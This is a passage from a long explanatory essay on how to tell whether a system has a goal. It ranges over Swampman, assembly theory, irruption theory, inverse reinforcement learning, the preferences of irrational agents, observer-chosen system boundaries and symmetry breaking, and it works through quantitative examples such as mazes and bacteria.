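It is less clear that a system's surroundings can determine exactly what it is aiming at. Millikan considers the suggestion that Swampman's thoughts are about whatever he is disposed to respond to. His actual encounters are a poor guide to this because he will sometimes mistake one person for another, so encounters he could have had must count too. But he could have met mechanical rabbits at Disneyland, or an Australian who looks just like one of Davidson's friends. If every possible encounter counted, his thoughts would be about far too many things, and Millikan sees no principled way to exclude some without appealing to history.

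The same problem arises with the bacterium, because it would approach either chemical. The organisational theorist can say that its goal is the sugar, because only the sugar keeps it alive. That argument is harder to make about Swampman and Davidson's friends, because he could survive without them.

The remaining possibility is that goals depend on who is describing the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. If having a goal just means being predictable in this way, the duplicate has the same goals as the original, because the predictions succeed equally often for both.

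Two physically identical systems could differ in having a goal if the observer's interests help determine whether a system has one. But then the same brain could be for thinking when a neurologist describes it and for eating when a cook does, so the difference wouldn't be in the brain. Similarly, an observer who knows that only one of two identical bacteria has ancestors may refuse to say that the other is looking for food, but knowing this doesn't help her predict where it will swim.

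### Whether an object can carry its history

Historical theories would have less trouble with the duplicate if an object's past were part of the object. The physicist Sara Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin defend such a view, which they call assembly theory.

They measure an object's complexity by its assembly index. Quanta Magazine's *A New Idea for How to Assemble Life* explains this as the smallest number of steps needed to make the object from its ingredients, where later steps can reuse anything already built. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 100*, Cronin introduces the idea with the word "abracadabra". Adding its letters one at a time takes ten joins, but "abra" occurs twice, so seven are enough: three to build "abra", three to add "c", "a" and "d", and one to attach a second "abra". A row of eleven *a*'s takes only five joins, because three doublings produce eight letters,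 and two more joins reuse the two-letter piece and add a single letter.

The other quantity is copy number, the number of identical copies of the object. A high assembly index alone proves little, since joining amino acids at random also makes complicated molecules. But the 20 standard amino acids can form 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, different chains of a hundred, so a random process would almost never make the same chain twice. Cronin says that one iPhone on Mars would already be suspicious, while ten identical ones could not have formed by chance. Many copies of an object with a high index suggest a process that makes it repeatedly, such as life.

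Walker regards the shortest path to an object as a physical attribute of it, and concludes that the object extends through time. This view doesn't seem to distinguish the bacterium from its duplicate. Identical structures have identical shortest paths, so both cells have the same assembly index, although the duplicate never went through those steps. The index describes the shortest possible history, which can be quite different from an object's actual history. Copy number doesn't distinguish them either, because the duplicate counts as one more copy.

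Assembly theory does offer a reason to think that such duplicates don't arise by chance. Walker and Cronin's team provided some evidence for the general approach in 2021, when they described a way to estimate the assembly index with mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into fragments. Samples from living things, including *E. coli*, yeast and beer, typically scored well above minerals and simple organic compounds. A few products of life scored low, among them a single malt whisky, but no non-living sample scored as high as the living ones typically did. Finding many copies of a very complex molecule would therefore be good grounds for believing that the copies had a history.

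The puzzle is about a single object that formed by coincidence, however unlikely. Quanta Magazine notes that finding just one complex molecule doesn't show how it was made. So assembly theory mainly implies that the duplicate won't form, and leaves open whether it would have a goal if it did.

Millikan has doubts about whether Swampman is possible, which she offers partly as comic relief. If a body has decayed in a swamp, reversing the motion of every particle should in principle put it back together. But the body would then be running backwards, with its cells growing younger and light leaving its eyes. Its particles would be moving differently from Davidson's, so it wouldn't be his duplicate. That rules out one way of making a Swampman, but there may be others.

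Hector Zenil, a computer scientist, objects that assembly theory reinvents existing measures of complexity, such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. The physicist Chiara Marletto replies that most such measures have little to do with real processes, and that Kolmogorov complexity assumes a device that can build anything the laws of physics allow. Cronin adds that the older measures can't tell an enzyme from a random chain of amino acids. This advantage seems to come from counting copies, since a random chain can also have a high assembly index.

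### The exclusion argument and the participation criterion

So far we have assumed that a system's physical state and the laws of nature fix its future, or at least the probabilities. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami think that if so, goals can't make a real difference. They draw on the exclusion argument, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed for mental causes. Their example is Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to.

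1. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The sufficient physical cause of Sid's climbing is a process in his brain.
3. If his wanting to climb is something other than that process, it has nothing left to do.
4. If his wanting is the same thing as that process, then the process does the work, and the fact that it is directed at an end adds nothing.

Froese and colleagues conclude that, in either case, the goal could be left out of the explanation without losing anything. They make this complaint about the autogen, Deacon and García-Valdecasas's hypothetical molecular system. They argue that its chemistry completely specifies what it does, so calling the closed shell its target makes no difference to what happens.

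They propose a participation criterion to exclude such cases. It must be possible in principle to distinguish behaviour directed at an end from other behaviour by measurement. They also require that the difference not come from physiological features that already have a sufficient explanation of their own. This second requirement is much harder to meet. A thermometer is enough to distinguish the thermostat from the jammed heater, but the switch and wiring explain the whole difference.

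A fully deterministic organism could never meet both requirements, because its physical state and surroundings would determine what it did next. If one could remove its end-directedness without changing its physical state, it would still do the same thing, so there would be no difference to measure.

Chance isn't enough by itself, because if the bacterium's physical state fixes its probability of turning at 0.3, a goal that didn't change that state would leave the probability at 0.3 too. Froese and colleagues need the amount of randomness to change when the organism is pursuing an end, and they propose this in irruption theory. They assume that an agent's motivations make a difference to its body, that nobody can measure how, and that the body's physical state doesn't fully determine its behaviour. An irruption is a change in the body that comes from the agent's motivation and that nobody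 could have predicted from its physiology.

To make room for irruptions, they cite interpretations of quantum mechanics on which even the whole previous state of the universe doesn't determine the result of a measurement. They suggest that living things amplify small irruptions into larger fluctuations and then respond to these appropriately. In physical terms, this amounts to rejecting step 2 of the identical-state argument. Two cells with the same microstate could have different chances of turning if one was pursuing something and the other wasn't.

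### Whether unpredictability shows purpose

Froese and colleagues conjecture that when meaning has more effect on behaviour, the underlying dynamics become less compressible, meaning that a full record of them needs a longer description. One measure of this is the entropy rate, the average amount of new information in each step. Suppose that a cell either turns or doesn't in each second, independently of what it did before, and write *p* for the probability that it turns. The entropy rate in bits per second is then

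*h* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.1, *h* is about 0.47, so a record of 1,000 seconds compresses to roughly 470 bits. If *p* rises to 0.3, the record needs about 880 bits. If their conjecture is right, an increase like this might be a sign that meaning was affecting the cell.

They call their proposals speculative and report no experiments of their own. An earlier version of the chapter, *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, predicted that end-directedness would speed up the production of thermodynamic entropy, which is a different quantity from the unpredictability of a record. In the later version, they suggest that irruptions could help an organism slow its energy use. Unless they say when each effect should occur, it will be hard to find evidence against the theory by measuring energy use.

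The closest thing to data is the cited research on brain activity, which links cognition with broken detailed balance. A system has detailed balance if it passes from any one state to another as often as it passes back. But a system can break detailed balance and still be predictable. A clock hand that always moves from 1 to 2 to 3 breaks it completely, yet its next position is easy to predict. So these results may show that a thinking brain is further from equilibrium without showing that its activity is less compressible.

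An obvious objection is that being unpredictable is not the same as having a goal. Radioactive atoms decay highly unpredictably, but they aren't trying to do anything. A hungry person walking to the fridge plainly has a goal and is easy to predict. Warming the water would make the bacterium's path more erratic without giving it a new goal.

Froese and colleagues say that the organism must also respond to the noise in an end-directed way, and they explain this response by constraints inside and outside the body. But they think constraints of this sort make a goal superfluous in other theories. If the constraints turn random fluctuations into sensible behaviour, the exclusion argument applies again. If they don't, it is unclear why the noise should help Sid climb the hill.

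An irruption would also be hard to recognise. The theory implies that its source is untraceable, so a rise in unpredictability could equally come from an unmeasured part of the body. Froese and colleagues accept that one should appeal to end-directedness only as a last resort, when no physiological cause is apparent. To rule out an unmeasured physical cause, an experimenter would need two organisms in the same physical state that still behaved with different probabilities, and she has no way of preparing such a pair.

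A less drastic way to keep goals effective is to reject step 4 of the exclusion argument. If Sid's wanting to climb is a process in his brain, it has all the effects of that process. Calling it superfluous would be like saying that a stove's heat doesn't boil the water because the motion of the stove's molecules does. If Sid had not wanted to climb, his brain would have been in a different state and he would probably have stayed at the bottom. Measurement can detect that difference, but it does so by finding a physical difference between a Sid who wants to climb and one who doesn't.

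## Naming the system and the goal before looking at the behaviour

Suppose Sid has already climbed the hill. One friend says he wanted to see the view, another says he wanted the exercise, and a third says he wanted to take exactly the steps he took. All three goals fit his walk, and a goal like the third would fit any walk. An observer who looks at the behaviour first can therefore always find a goal to match it, even if the system has none.

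### A goal that fits any record

Economists and decision theorists often describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Write *h*₀ for the complete history of what a system did, and define

*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*₀, and *U*(*h*) = 0 for every other history

The system did *h*₀, so it scored 1, the highest score it could have got. In the same way, a stone that lay on a windowsill all afternoon maximised the function that assigns 1 to lying there all afternoon.

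The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to argue that an agent can maximise a utility function without having a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows him in concluding that any behaviour is compatible with consistent preferences, because the agent could prefer its actual history to all others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a similar construction to show that a suitable reward exists for any achievable behaviour a designer might want. The agent receives this reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to a chosen set.

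The stone's utility function fits what the stone did, but it is useless. It gives 0 to every history except the one that happened, so we can't use it to predict what the stone would have done if someone had nudged it.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. One way to look for such a connection is to limit the goals an observer may propose. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that no reward that depends only on the current situation and the action taken in it can express certain tasks.

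Suppose, for example, that an animal passes two junctions every day. On some days it turns left at both and on others it turns right at both, but it never mixes the two. An observer might claim that it prefers these two routes to all others because it gets a fixed reward for each turn. Write *L*₁ and *R*₁ for the rewards at the first junction, and *L*₂ and *R*₂ for those at the second. If the animal likes its two routes equally, then *L*₁ + *L*₂ and *R*₁ + *R*₂ have the same value, *V*. The two mixed routes use the same four rewards, so their values add up to 2*V*, and at least one of them must be worth *V* or more. The animal would then have no reason to avoid that route, so the observer's claim is false whatever the rewards are. An observer who allows only this kind of goal can therefore be wrong, unlike the observer of the stone.

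### What choices reveal about rewards

Restricting the kind of goal still leaves many candidates. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. They assumed that the observer knows the agent behaves optimally, and found that many different rewards would usually make the same behaviour optimal. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out the extreme case, where a reward that is the same whatever the agent does makes every action optimal.

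Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. To do this, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the observer has to limit the size of the reward and may also want to favour rewards that are zero in most places. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the observer rather than the behaviour.

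An agent that sometimes makes worse choices gives away more than one that always makes the best choice, because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option is than another. Cao and colleagues analyse agents of this kind. At a fork, such an agent goes left or right with probabilities in the ratio

*P*(left) / *P*(right) = exp[(*Q*(left) − *Q*(right)) / *λ*]

Here *Q* is the total value of an option, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows, and *λ* measures how random the agent's choices are. Suppose *λ* is 1 and an animal goes left 73 per cent of the time. Then the difference in *Q* is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so going left is worth 1 more in total. But the frequencies at the fork would be the same whether going left brought a drink at once or nothing until a larger meal further on.

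Recording its choices everywhere else doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are ten places, with two possible actions in each. A full description of the reward needs 20 numbers, one for each action in each place. The observer learns only ten independent frequencies, because in each place the probability of going right is 1 minus the probability of going left. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each place. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however much data the observer collects from the same environment.

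Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover an agent's reward, apart from an added constant, by watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments. Watching agents that share the reward but discount the future at two different rates also works. In the heated room, shutting the window would change the environment enough to reveal the thermostat's setting.

This matters because people usually ascribe a goal to predict what a system will do in a new situation. When the drink dries up, the animal will lose interest in the left path if it was going there for the drink, but not if it was going there for the meal.

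### Goals and mistakes

These results depend on knowing how well the agent pursues its reward. Without that knowledge, we can't tell why the patient with cerebellar disease spilled the glass of water. He might have wanted to drink and had poor control of his hand, or he might have wanted to spill the water and had excellent control.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats this problem in general. It describes an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward and the planner *p* is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *π* = *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, so an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can attribute any goal to anything.

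A natural reply is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest pair is the one with the shortest program. They then construct some absurd pairs that are almost as simple as possible:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces *π* whatever the reward is.
- The agent gets a reward for each action it takes, simply for taking that action, and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
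- The agent gets a penalty for each action it takes, and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each pair reproduces the behaviour perfectly. To see why they are so simple, suppose that the shortest program for the behaviour is 1,000 bits long, that 20 more bits are enough to turn the behaviour into one of these pairs, and that 20 bits are also enough to turn any pair back into behaviour. The absurd pairs then take at most 1,020 bits each. No pair can take fewer than 980 bits, because adding 20 bits to it would give a program for the behaviour shorter than 1,000 bits. A sensible account of what the agent wants could therefore be at most 40 bits shorter than the absurd ones.

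Another difficulty is that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. A chess player who usually wins may want to win and choose good moves, or she may want to lose and choose the moves that are worst for losing. The second description only adds two minus signs, which takes hardly any more bits, so we can't rule it out by preferring simpler descriptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is normally more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include exactly how the agent goes wrong. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's goals would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree, both between and within cultures,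 about what counts as a mistake, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine which choices are mistakes.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair was the shortest. They reply that such a language would be unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Their argument is also limited to behaviour. Someone who opened the thermostat and found a dial set to 20 °C would have another kind of evidence, although she would still have to decide what the dial stood for.

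This ambiguity, unlike the one about rewards, can remain even when the observer tries more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and the absurd pairs still fit. Yet people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. A claim about a goal therefore needs a claim about competence to go with it. For example, "the bacterium is trying to reach the sugar" predicts very little unless we also specify how often it should succeed.

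### Ten choices and 1,024 paths

Suppose an animal runs through a maze with ten forks, turning left or right at each, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. One observer thinks it is heading for a goal, while another thinks it turns at random and is equally likely to go left or right at every fork.

If the first observer names one goal beforehand, and that goal implies a particular turn at each fork, then a coin-tosser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten turns. A perfect match would be good evidence against coin-tossing. But if she waits until the run is over and then chooses from 1,024 goals, one for each possible path, one of them will always fit, so finding it is not evidence against coin-tossing.

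Counting bits gives the same answer. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so recording the path without mentioning a goal takes 10 bits. Naming the right goal makes that record unnecessary, because the path follows from the goal. But picking out one goal from 1,024 also takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so the description is no shorter.

Many cases fall in between, where the observer has a shortlist of possible goals. In the table, each goal on the shortlist is assumed to imply a different path.

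| Goals on the shortlist | Chance that one fits a coin-tosser | Bits to name the goal | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 3 | 7 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 5 | 5 |
| 256 | 25% | 8 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

A goal named afterwards can still be useful. If the maze had 100 forks and one of the 1,024 goals predicted every turn, naming that goal would still take 10 bits, but it would explain 100 bits of turns. The observer can also use the first ten turns to choose a goal and the next ten to test it. In either case, the goal has to account for more than the observer used to pick it. Numerical scores for goal-directedness often penalise flexible goals in a similar way.

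Allowing mistakes also makes a false match more likely. Of the 1,024 paths a coin-tosser could take, 11 match the goal on at least nine of the ten turns, and 56 match on at least eight. So an observer who decides afterwards to forgive two wrong turns raises the chance of a false match from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent. If she forgives five, every possible path matches at least one of the goals "always go left" and "always go right", because any ten turns include at least five in one direction.

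The observer can also mislead herself by choosing when to start and stop. In 100 coin tosses, the chance of getting ten heads in a row somewhere is about 4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for ten particular tosses. Similarly, an observer who searches a long recording for the stretch in which the animal seems most determined has many chances to find one that looks that way by luck.

Predicting a system's behaviour better than chance doesn't show that the system has a goal. Someone could say beforehand that a ball will reach the bottom of a bowl and be right ten times out of ten, but they could predict that just as well from the slope and gravity. Naming the goal in advance prevents one kind of mistake, that of treating a description chosen to fit the observed behaviour as a prediction of it.

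### How readily people see goals

People make this mistake easily because they hardly notice themselves choosing a goal. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel reported an experiment in which 34 students watched a short animated film and wrote down what happened. The film showed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. Only one student described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. The rest described the shapes as living things, usually people, doing things like chasing, fighting and hiding.

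Infants seem to do something similar. In a 1995 study, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier and reached a large circle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then removed the barrier. In some of the new animations, the small circle made the same jump, although nothing was in its way. In others, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen that movement many times.

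A control group had seen the small circle make the same jump while the barrier stood to one side, where it blocked nothing. These infants showed no such difference between the new animations. The first group therefore seems to have expected the small circle to take a direct route to the large one when one was available, and was probably not just reacting to the shape of the movement. Looking time is, however, indirect evidence of what an infant expects.

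The expectation that agents take efficient routes is a good example of the shared assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. It greatly narrows the possible goals and is often correct, since most things that jump over barriers are trying to get somewhere. But it can also lead observers to attribute goals to things that have none, as it did with the circles.

The viewers were partly right about the films, however. The filmmaker had designed the movements for a purpose, but the viewers attributed that purpose to the wrong system.

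### Where the system ends

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues that whether a system has a goal depends on where the observer draws its boundary. She starts from the idea that goal-directed behaviour is flexible. If a car makes one trip across a city to a car park, the car park may or may not be its goal. If the car gets there from anywhere in the city and in any traffic, it is reasonable to say that the car park is its goal.

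Many starting states then lead to one end state, or to a few. Suppose a system starts in one of eight equally likely states and always finishes in the same one. At the start, it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to specify the system's state. At the end, it takes none, and nobody can tell from the final state which state the system started in.

But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of everything at the end would still determine the beginning. The missing 3 bits must therefore be outside the system or in details the observer doesn't track. For the system to do the same thing repeatedly, something has to keep carrying this information away. Samengo gives the example of animal cells, which take in well-ordered glucose molecules and oxygen and give out carbon dioxide, water and heat.

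This has a minimum cost. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information releases heat. Samengo gives the minimum as *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* for each bit, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. The usual, slightly lower figure is *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2. In a warm room at 300 K, it comes to

3 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

To show why the boundary matters, Samengo uses Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. If the system is only the gas, then many starting arrangements have led to a much smaller set, and an observer could say that the gas wanted to shrink. But the demon had to track the molecules to work the door, and its memory still contains that record. If the system includes the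 demon and its memory, no information has left it, so the same events fail Samengo's test.

A heated room works the same way. Suppose it starts the day at any whole number of degrees from 12 to 19 °C, and the thermostat always brings it to about 20 °C. But the heater runs longer after a colder start, so the electricity meter ends on a different reading for each starting temperature. If the observer includes the meter in the system, the final state still shows how warm the room was at the start.

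Samengo concludes that goals depend on the choices observers make. She says plants grow because we use the word "plant" for what comes up every spring, not for the dirt left behind every autumn. In an online discussion of her essay, William Ekeson objected that living things regulate themselves whether or not anyone is watching. Samengo replied that she didn't know where to draw the line between living and non-living things, and that she preferred a purely quantitative condition.

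Ekeson has a point. The observer chooses which question to ask when she chooses the boundary, but it doesn't follow that she decides the answer. Once she has chosen the gas without the demon, it is a fact about the gas that its starting arrangement no longer shows. Similarly, a country's population depends on where its borders are, but any given set of borders has a correct figure.

A more serious problem is that the condition is too easy to meet. Without friction, a ball released from any of eight places on the side of a bowl would roll back and forth forever, returning each time to its starting height, so its motion would preserve some information about where it started. With friction, it stops at the bottom wherever it started, and that information goes into tiny movements of the molecules in the bowl and the air. A 10-gram ball released 5 cm above the bottom gives off about 0.005 joules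 as it settles, which is nearly 6 × 10¹⁷ times the minimum for erasing 3 bits. The ball therefore meets Samengo's condition, so the condition can't be what separates the ball from the bacterium.

Samengo accepts this consequence, writing that any local decrease in entropy, however trivial, appears to be enough for an observer to ascribe a goal. (Entropy here measures how many states the system might be in, so it falls by 3 bits for the eight starts.) But she adds that observers ascribe a goal only when the source of the order is hidden or would take too much effort to describe, and when the goal gives good predictions. Someone who can't see the demon may predict the gas well by saying that it wants to shrink. If the demon doesn't work on weekends, that description starts to fail, and the observer needs a better one.

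This explains why nobody gives the ball a goal, since the slope is visible and easy to describe. But it makes the difference between the ball and the bacterium depend partly on what the observer knows. If someone covered the bowl with a cloth, a person who had never seen the bowl might find it useful to say that the ball wanted to reach the middle, even though the ball itself had not changed.

It is also doubtful whether every goal requires a loss of information. Another commenter suggested that a system might have the goal of carrying out a computation in which no entropy changes. Samengo answered that such a computation only relabels its input, whereas a system with a goal should be able to reach the same result under different conditions. That seems right for the goal of reaching a place, but it is less clear for an animal that zigzags unpredictably to escape a predator. The animal might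 end up almost anywhere from one starting point, so the entropy of its position rises. Samengo could say that the goal is to be alive, and that many different starts lead there. The test would then apply to whether the animal is alive, not to its position, so the observer has to decide which features to track as well as where to draw the boundary.

### What to write down in advance

All of these choices are harmless if the observer makes them before seeing the behaviour. Suppose she wants to test whether a bacterium swims towards sugar. She runs ten trials, each time releasing a fresh cell in the middle of a clean chamber with two identical arms. Before each trial, she tosses a coin to decide which arm will contain the sugar, because if it were always on the left, "go to the sugar" and "go left" would predict the same results. Before the first trial, she could write down the following.

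| What to state | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | A single cell of a named strain, unfed for an hour | She leaves out the cells that didn't respond, on the grounds that they were unhealthy |
| Boundary | The cell's outer surface, including the filaments it swims with; the water, the sugar and any current are outside | She credits the cell with a movement that the current caused |
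| Goal | To be in the arm with the sugar | She counts a cell in the other arm as exploring or avoiding crowds |
| Time span | Ten minutes from release, with the position recorded at the end | She stops the clock when the cell happens to be in the right place |
| Failure | The claim fails if fewer than nine of the ten cells are in the sugar arm | She forgives as many misses as the results require |

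The last row has to distinguish a cell missing its goal from the claim being false. The claim allows one of the ten cells to end up in the wrong arm, missing its goal if it had one, but two would refute the claim as she stated it. If the sugar had no effect on where the cells swam, each would be equally likely to end up in either arm, and ten cells would pass the test 11 times in 1,024, or about 1 per cent of the time.

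When she sets the required success rate, she also states how competent she expects the cells to be. She could base the rate on earlier trials, as long as she doesn't count those trials again as evidence. If she has no idea how well the cells should do, she isn't ready to test this claim, but she can run trials to find out.

Failing the test wouldn't show that the bacterium had no goal, because the cells might have been pursuing something else or been less capable than she expected. She can revise any row of the table in light of the results, as long as she tests the new version on new cells.

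## Goals as choices between equal options, selected by a possible outcome

When an animal reaches a fork between two identical arms of a maze, the shape of the maze gives it no reason to prefer either. If it goes left because it has learned that there is food there, the prospect of food has determined its choice. One proposal about goals generalises this case. A system starts with several equivalent options and ends up taking one, a change that physicists call symmetry breaking. Under this proposal, the system has a goal if a possible future outcome selects the option.

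The proposal excludes the ball in the bowl, which can only end up in one place. It also allows for failure, because the outcome only has to be possible. The animal can have food as its goal even if the food is gone when it arrives.

This proposal is best treated as having no single author, because its parts come from different writers. The John Templeton Foundation describes a research project on how possible futures can causally influence the present, but the description doesn't mention symmetry breaking. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, come close to the proposal. They say that agency begins once an organism's internal organisation adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in light of possible futures. They reserve "goal-directedness" for the weaker condition of maintaining or reaching the kind of organisation that survival depends on. They want a stricter standard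 for agency because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour.

### One equation for a choice

In physics, according to *From Physics to Biology by Extending Criticality and Symmetry Breakings* (2011), a symmetry is a transformation that leaves the relevant aspects of a system unchanged. Exchanging left and right in a maze with identical arms is an example. A short equation shows how such a symmetry can break:

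d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *x*³ + *h*

Here *x* is the system's position, negative on the left and positive on the right. The number *r* determines whether the middle is stable, and *h* is any bias towards one side.

Suppose at first that *h* is 0. If *r* is negative, the system returns to *x* = 0 after every small push, like a ball in a bowl. If *r* is positive, *x* = 0 becomes the top of a ridge between two valleys, whose lowest points are at √*r* and −√*r*. With *r* = 1, they are at 1 and −1.

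The two valleys are equivalent because swapping left and right does not change the equation. A ball placed exactly at 0 would stay there forever, but real systems have noise, or small random disturbances, which the ridge magnifies. A ball that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.9 after about 7.6 units of time, and one that starts at −0.001 reaches −0.9 in the same time. Over many runs, about half the balls go each way.

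When *h* is 0.1, a ball that starts at 0 moves right, because d*x*/d*t* is 0.1 there. The left valley still exists, at about −0.95, but the ball would end up there only if a disturbance pushed it below −0.10. If *h* is greater than 0.385, the left valley disappears, so there is no longer a choice.

A small bias therefore competes with the noise. If random kicks add a variance of *σ*² to the position in each unit of time, then for *r* = 1 and weak noise, the chance that a ball starting at 0 goes right is approximately

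*P*(right) = Φ(√2 *h*/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With *σ* = 0.1, a bias of 0.01 sends 56 per cent of the balls to the right, and a bias of 0.09 sends 90 per cent.

Magnets behave in a similar way. Hugh Desmond's *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* describes a magnetic metal that is hot enough for its atomic spins to have no preferred direction. As it cools below a certain temperature, regions form in which the spins line up, although nothing outside the metal has determined the direction. Cooling corresponds to raising *r* from negative to positive, and an external magnetic field would correspond to *h*.

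The equation also shows a problem with the proposal's wording. The options are equivalent only if *h* is exactly 0, in which case only noise selects between them. If *h* has any other value, something besides noise selects between them, but they are no longer equivalent. The proposal makes sense only if "equivalent" means equivalent apart from whatever connects the system to the outcome.

### How an outcome can do the selecting

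James Clerk Maxwell noticed that some systems reach a point where their path divides and the forces acting on them don't determine which branch they take. He concluded that the branch must be determined by a principle that was "extra physical (but not extra natural)", in a passage that *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena. A Critical Study of Physical Interpretations* (2020) quotes. But a divided path doesn't by itself show that a goal selects the branch. A ball on a ridge needs no extra principle, because noise or a slight tilt is enough to send it one way.

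As with the thermostat's error, something in the present has to stand in for the future outcome. In the equation this is *h*, so *h* must depend on which option would lead to the meal.

A learned model could provide such a bias. If an animal has found food on the left several times, its brain now differs from that of an animal that found food on the right, and the difference biases its next turn. Evolution could also provide one, as with the bacterium's tendency to keep going when the sugar concentration is rising. In both cases, past outcomes produced the present bias, and the future outcome is only what the bias will lead to if the world still works as it did.

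*Resonances, Unstable Systems and Irreversibility* suggests, as an analogy, representing the influence of a goal on a decision by a mathematical quantity that grows backwards in time. The quantity represents a goal or "vision of the future" that a person has in the present, so the paper is not describing a future outcome that literally influences the decision. The symmetry breaking it discusses concerns the direction of time and the separation of mind from matter, rather than a choice between equal options.

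A more careful version of the proposal would be that a system has a goal when its choice depends on some present condition that varies with where the outcome can be obtained. An experimenter can measure this dependence.

### A maze with two arms

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin before each trial to decide which arm of a maze will contain food. She plays a high tone if the food is on the left and a low tone if it is on the right. After training, the animal enters the arm with the food on 90 per cent of trials and does equally well on both sides.

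We can express this in bits. Before we know where the food is, the animal is equally likely to go left or right, so its choice carries 1 bit of uncertainty. Once we know where the food is, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the animal's choice and the location of the food. It would be 0 if the animal chose the food's location half the time and 1 if it always did. If it did so 75 per cent of the time, the mutual information would be only 0.19.

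An animal that always goes left gets no credit on this measure, even if the food is on the left on 90 per cent of trials, whereas a simple count of matches would score it at 90 per cent.

Mutual information shows that choices depend on the food, but not whether the animal is seeking or avoiding it. An animal that went to the *empty* arm on 90 per cent of trials would also score 0.53 bits, so the experimenter has to report how often the animal chose the arm with the food as well.

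The figure also doesn't show where the mistakes come from. The animal might follow perfectly accurate tones 90 per cent of the time, or it might always follow tones that are correct 90 per cent of the time. The mistakes could also come from both sources. If the tones are the animal's only source of information, its choices can't share more bits with the food's location than the tones do. If the experimenter turns off the sound, the 0.53 bits fall to 0. The food is still there, so this shows directly that it affected the choice only through something present.

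### When the cue and the outcome come apart

A ball can do better than the animal. The experimenter puts it on a ridge between two valleys, tosses a coin to decide which valley will contain the food, and tilts the ridge that way. If there is almost no noise, the ball rolls to the food every time, so its "choices" share a full bit of information with the food's location. The two valleys were equivalent until the tilt, and the tilt depended on where the food was. But nobody would say the ball wanted the food, because the same tilt would have sent it into the same valley even if that valley had been empty.

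This suggests a further condition, that the choice should follow the outcome when the experimenter separates the outcome from its usual cue. She can give the same outcome a new cue, for instance by replacing the tones with lights and leaving the ridge level. She can also pair an old cue with a new outcome, by playing the high tone when the food is on the right or tilting the ridge away from the food.

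| Arrangement | Ball on the ridge | Animal that responds only to the tones | Animal that follows the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cues | Goes to the food | Goes to the food | Goes to the food |
| Lights instead of the old cues | Goes either way at random | Goes either way at random | Goes to the food, after practice |
| Old cues reversed | Goes to the empty side | Goes to the empty side | Goes to the food, after practice |

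With the cues reversed, the ball is wrong on every trial but still shares 1 bit with the food's location, so an experimenter who calculated only the shared information would miss the difference between the ball and the animal.

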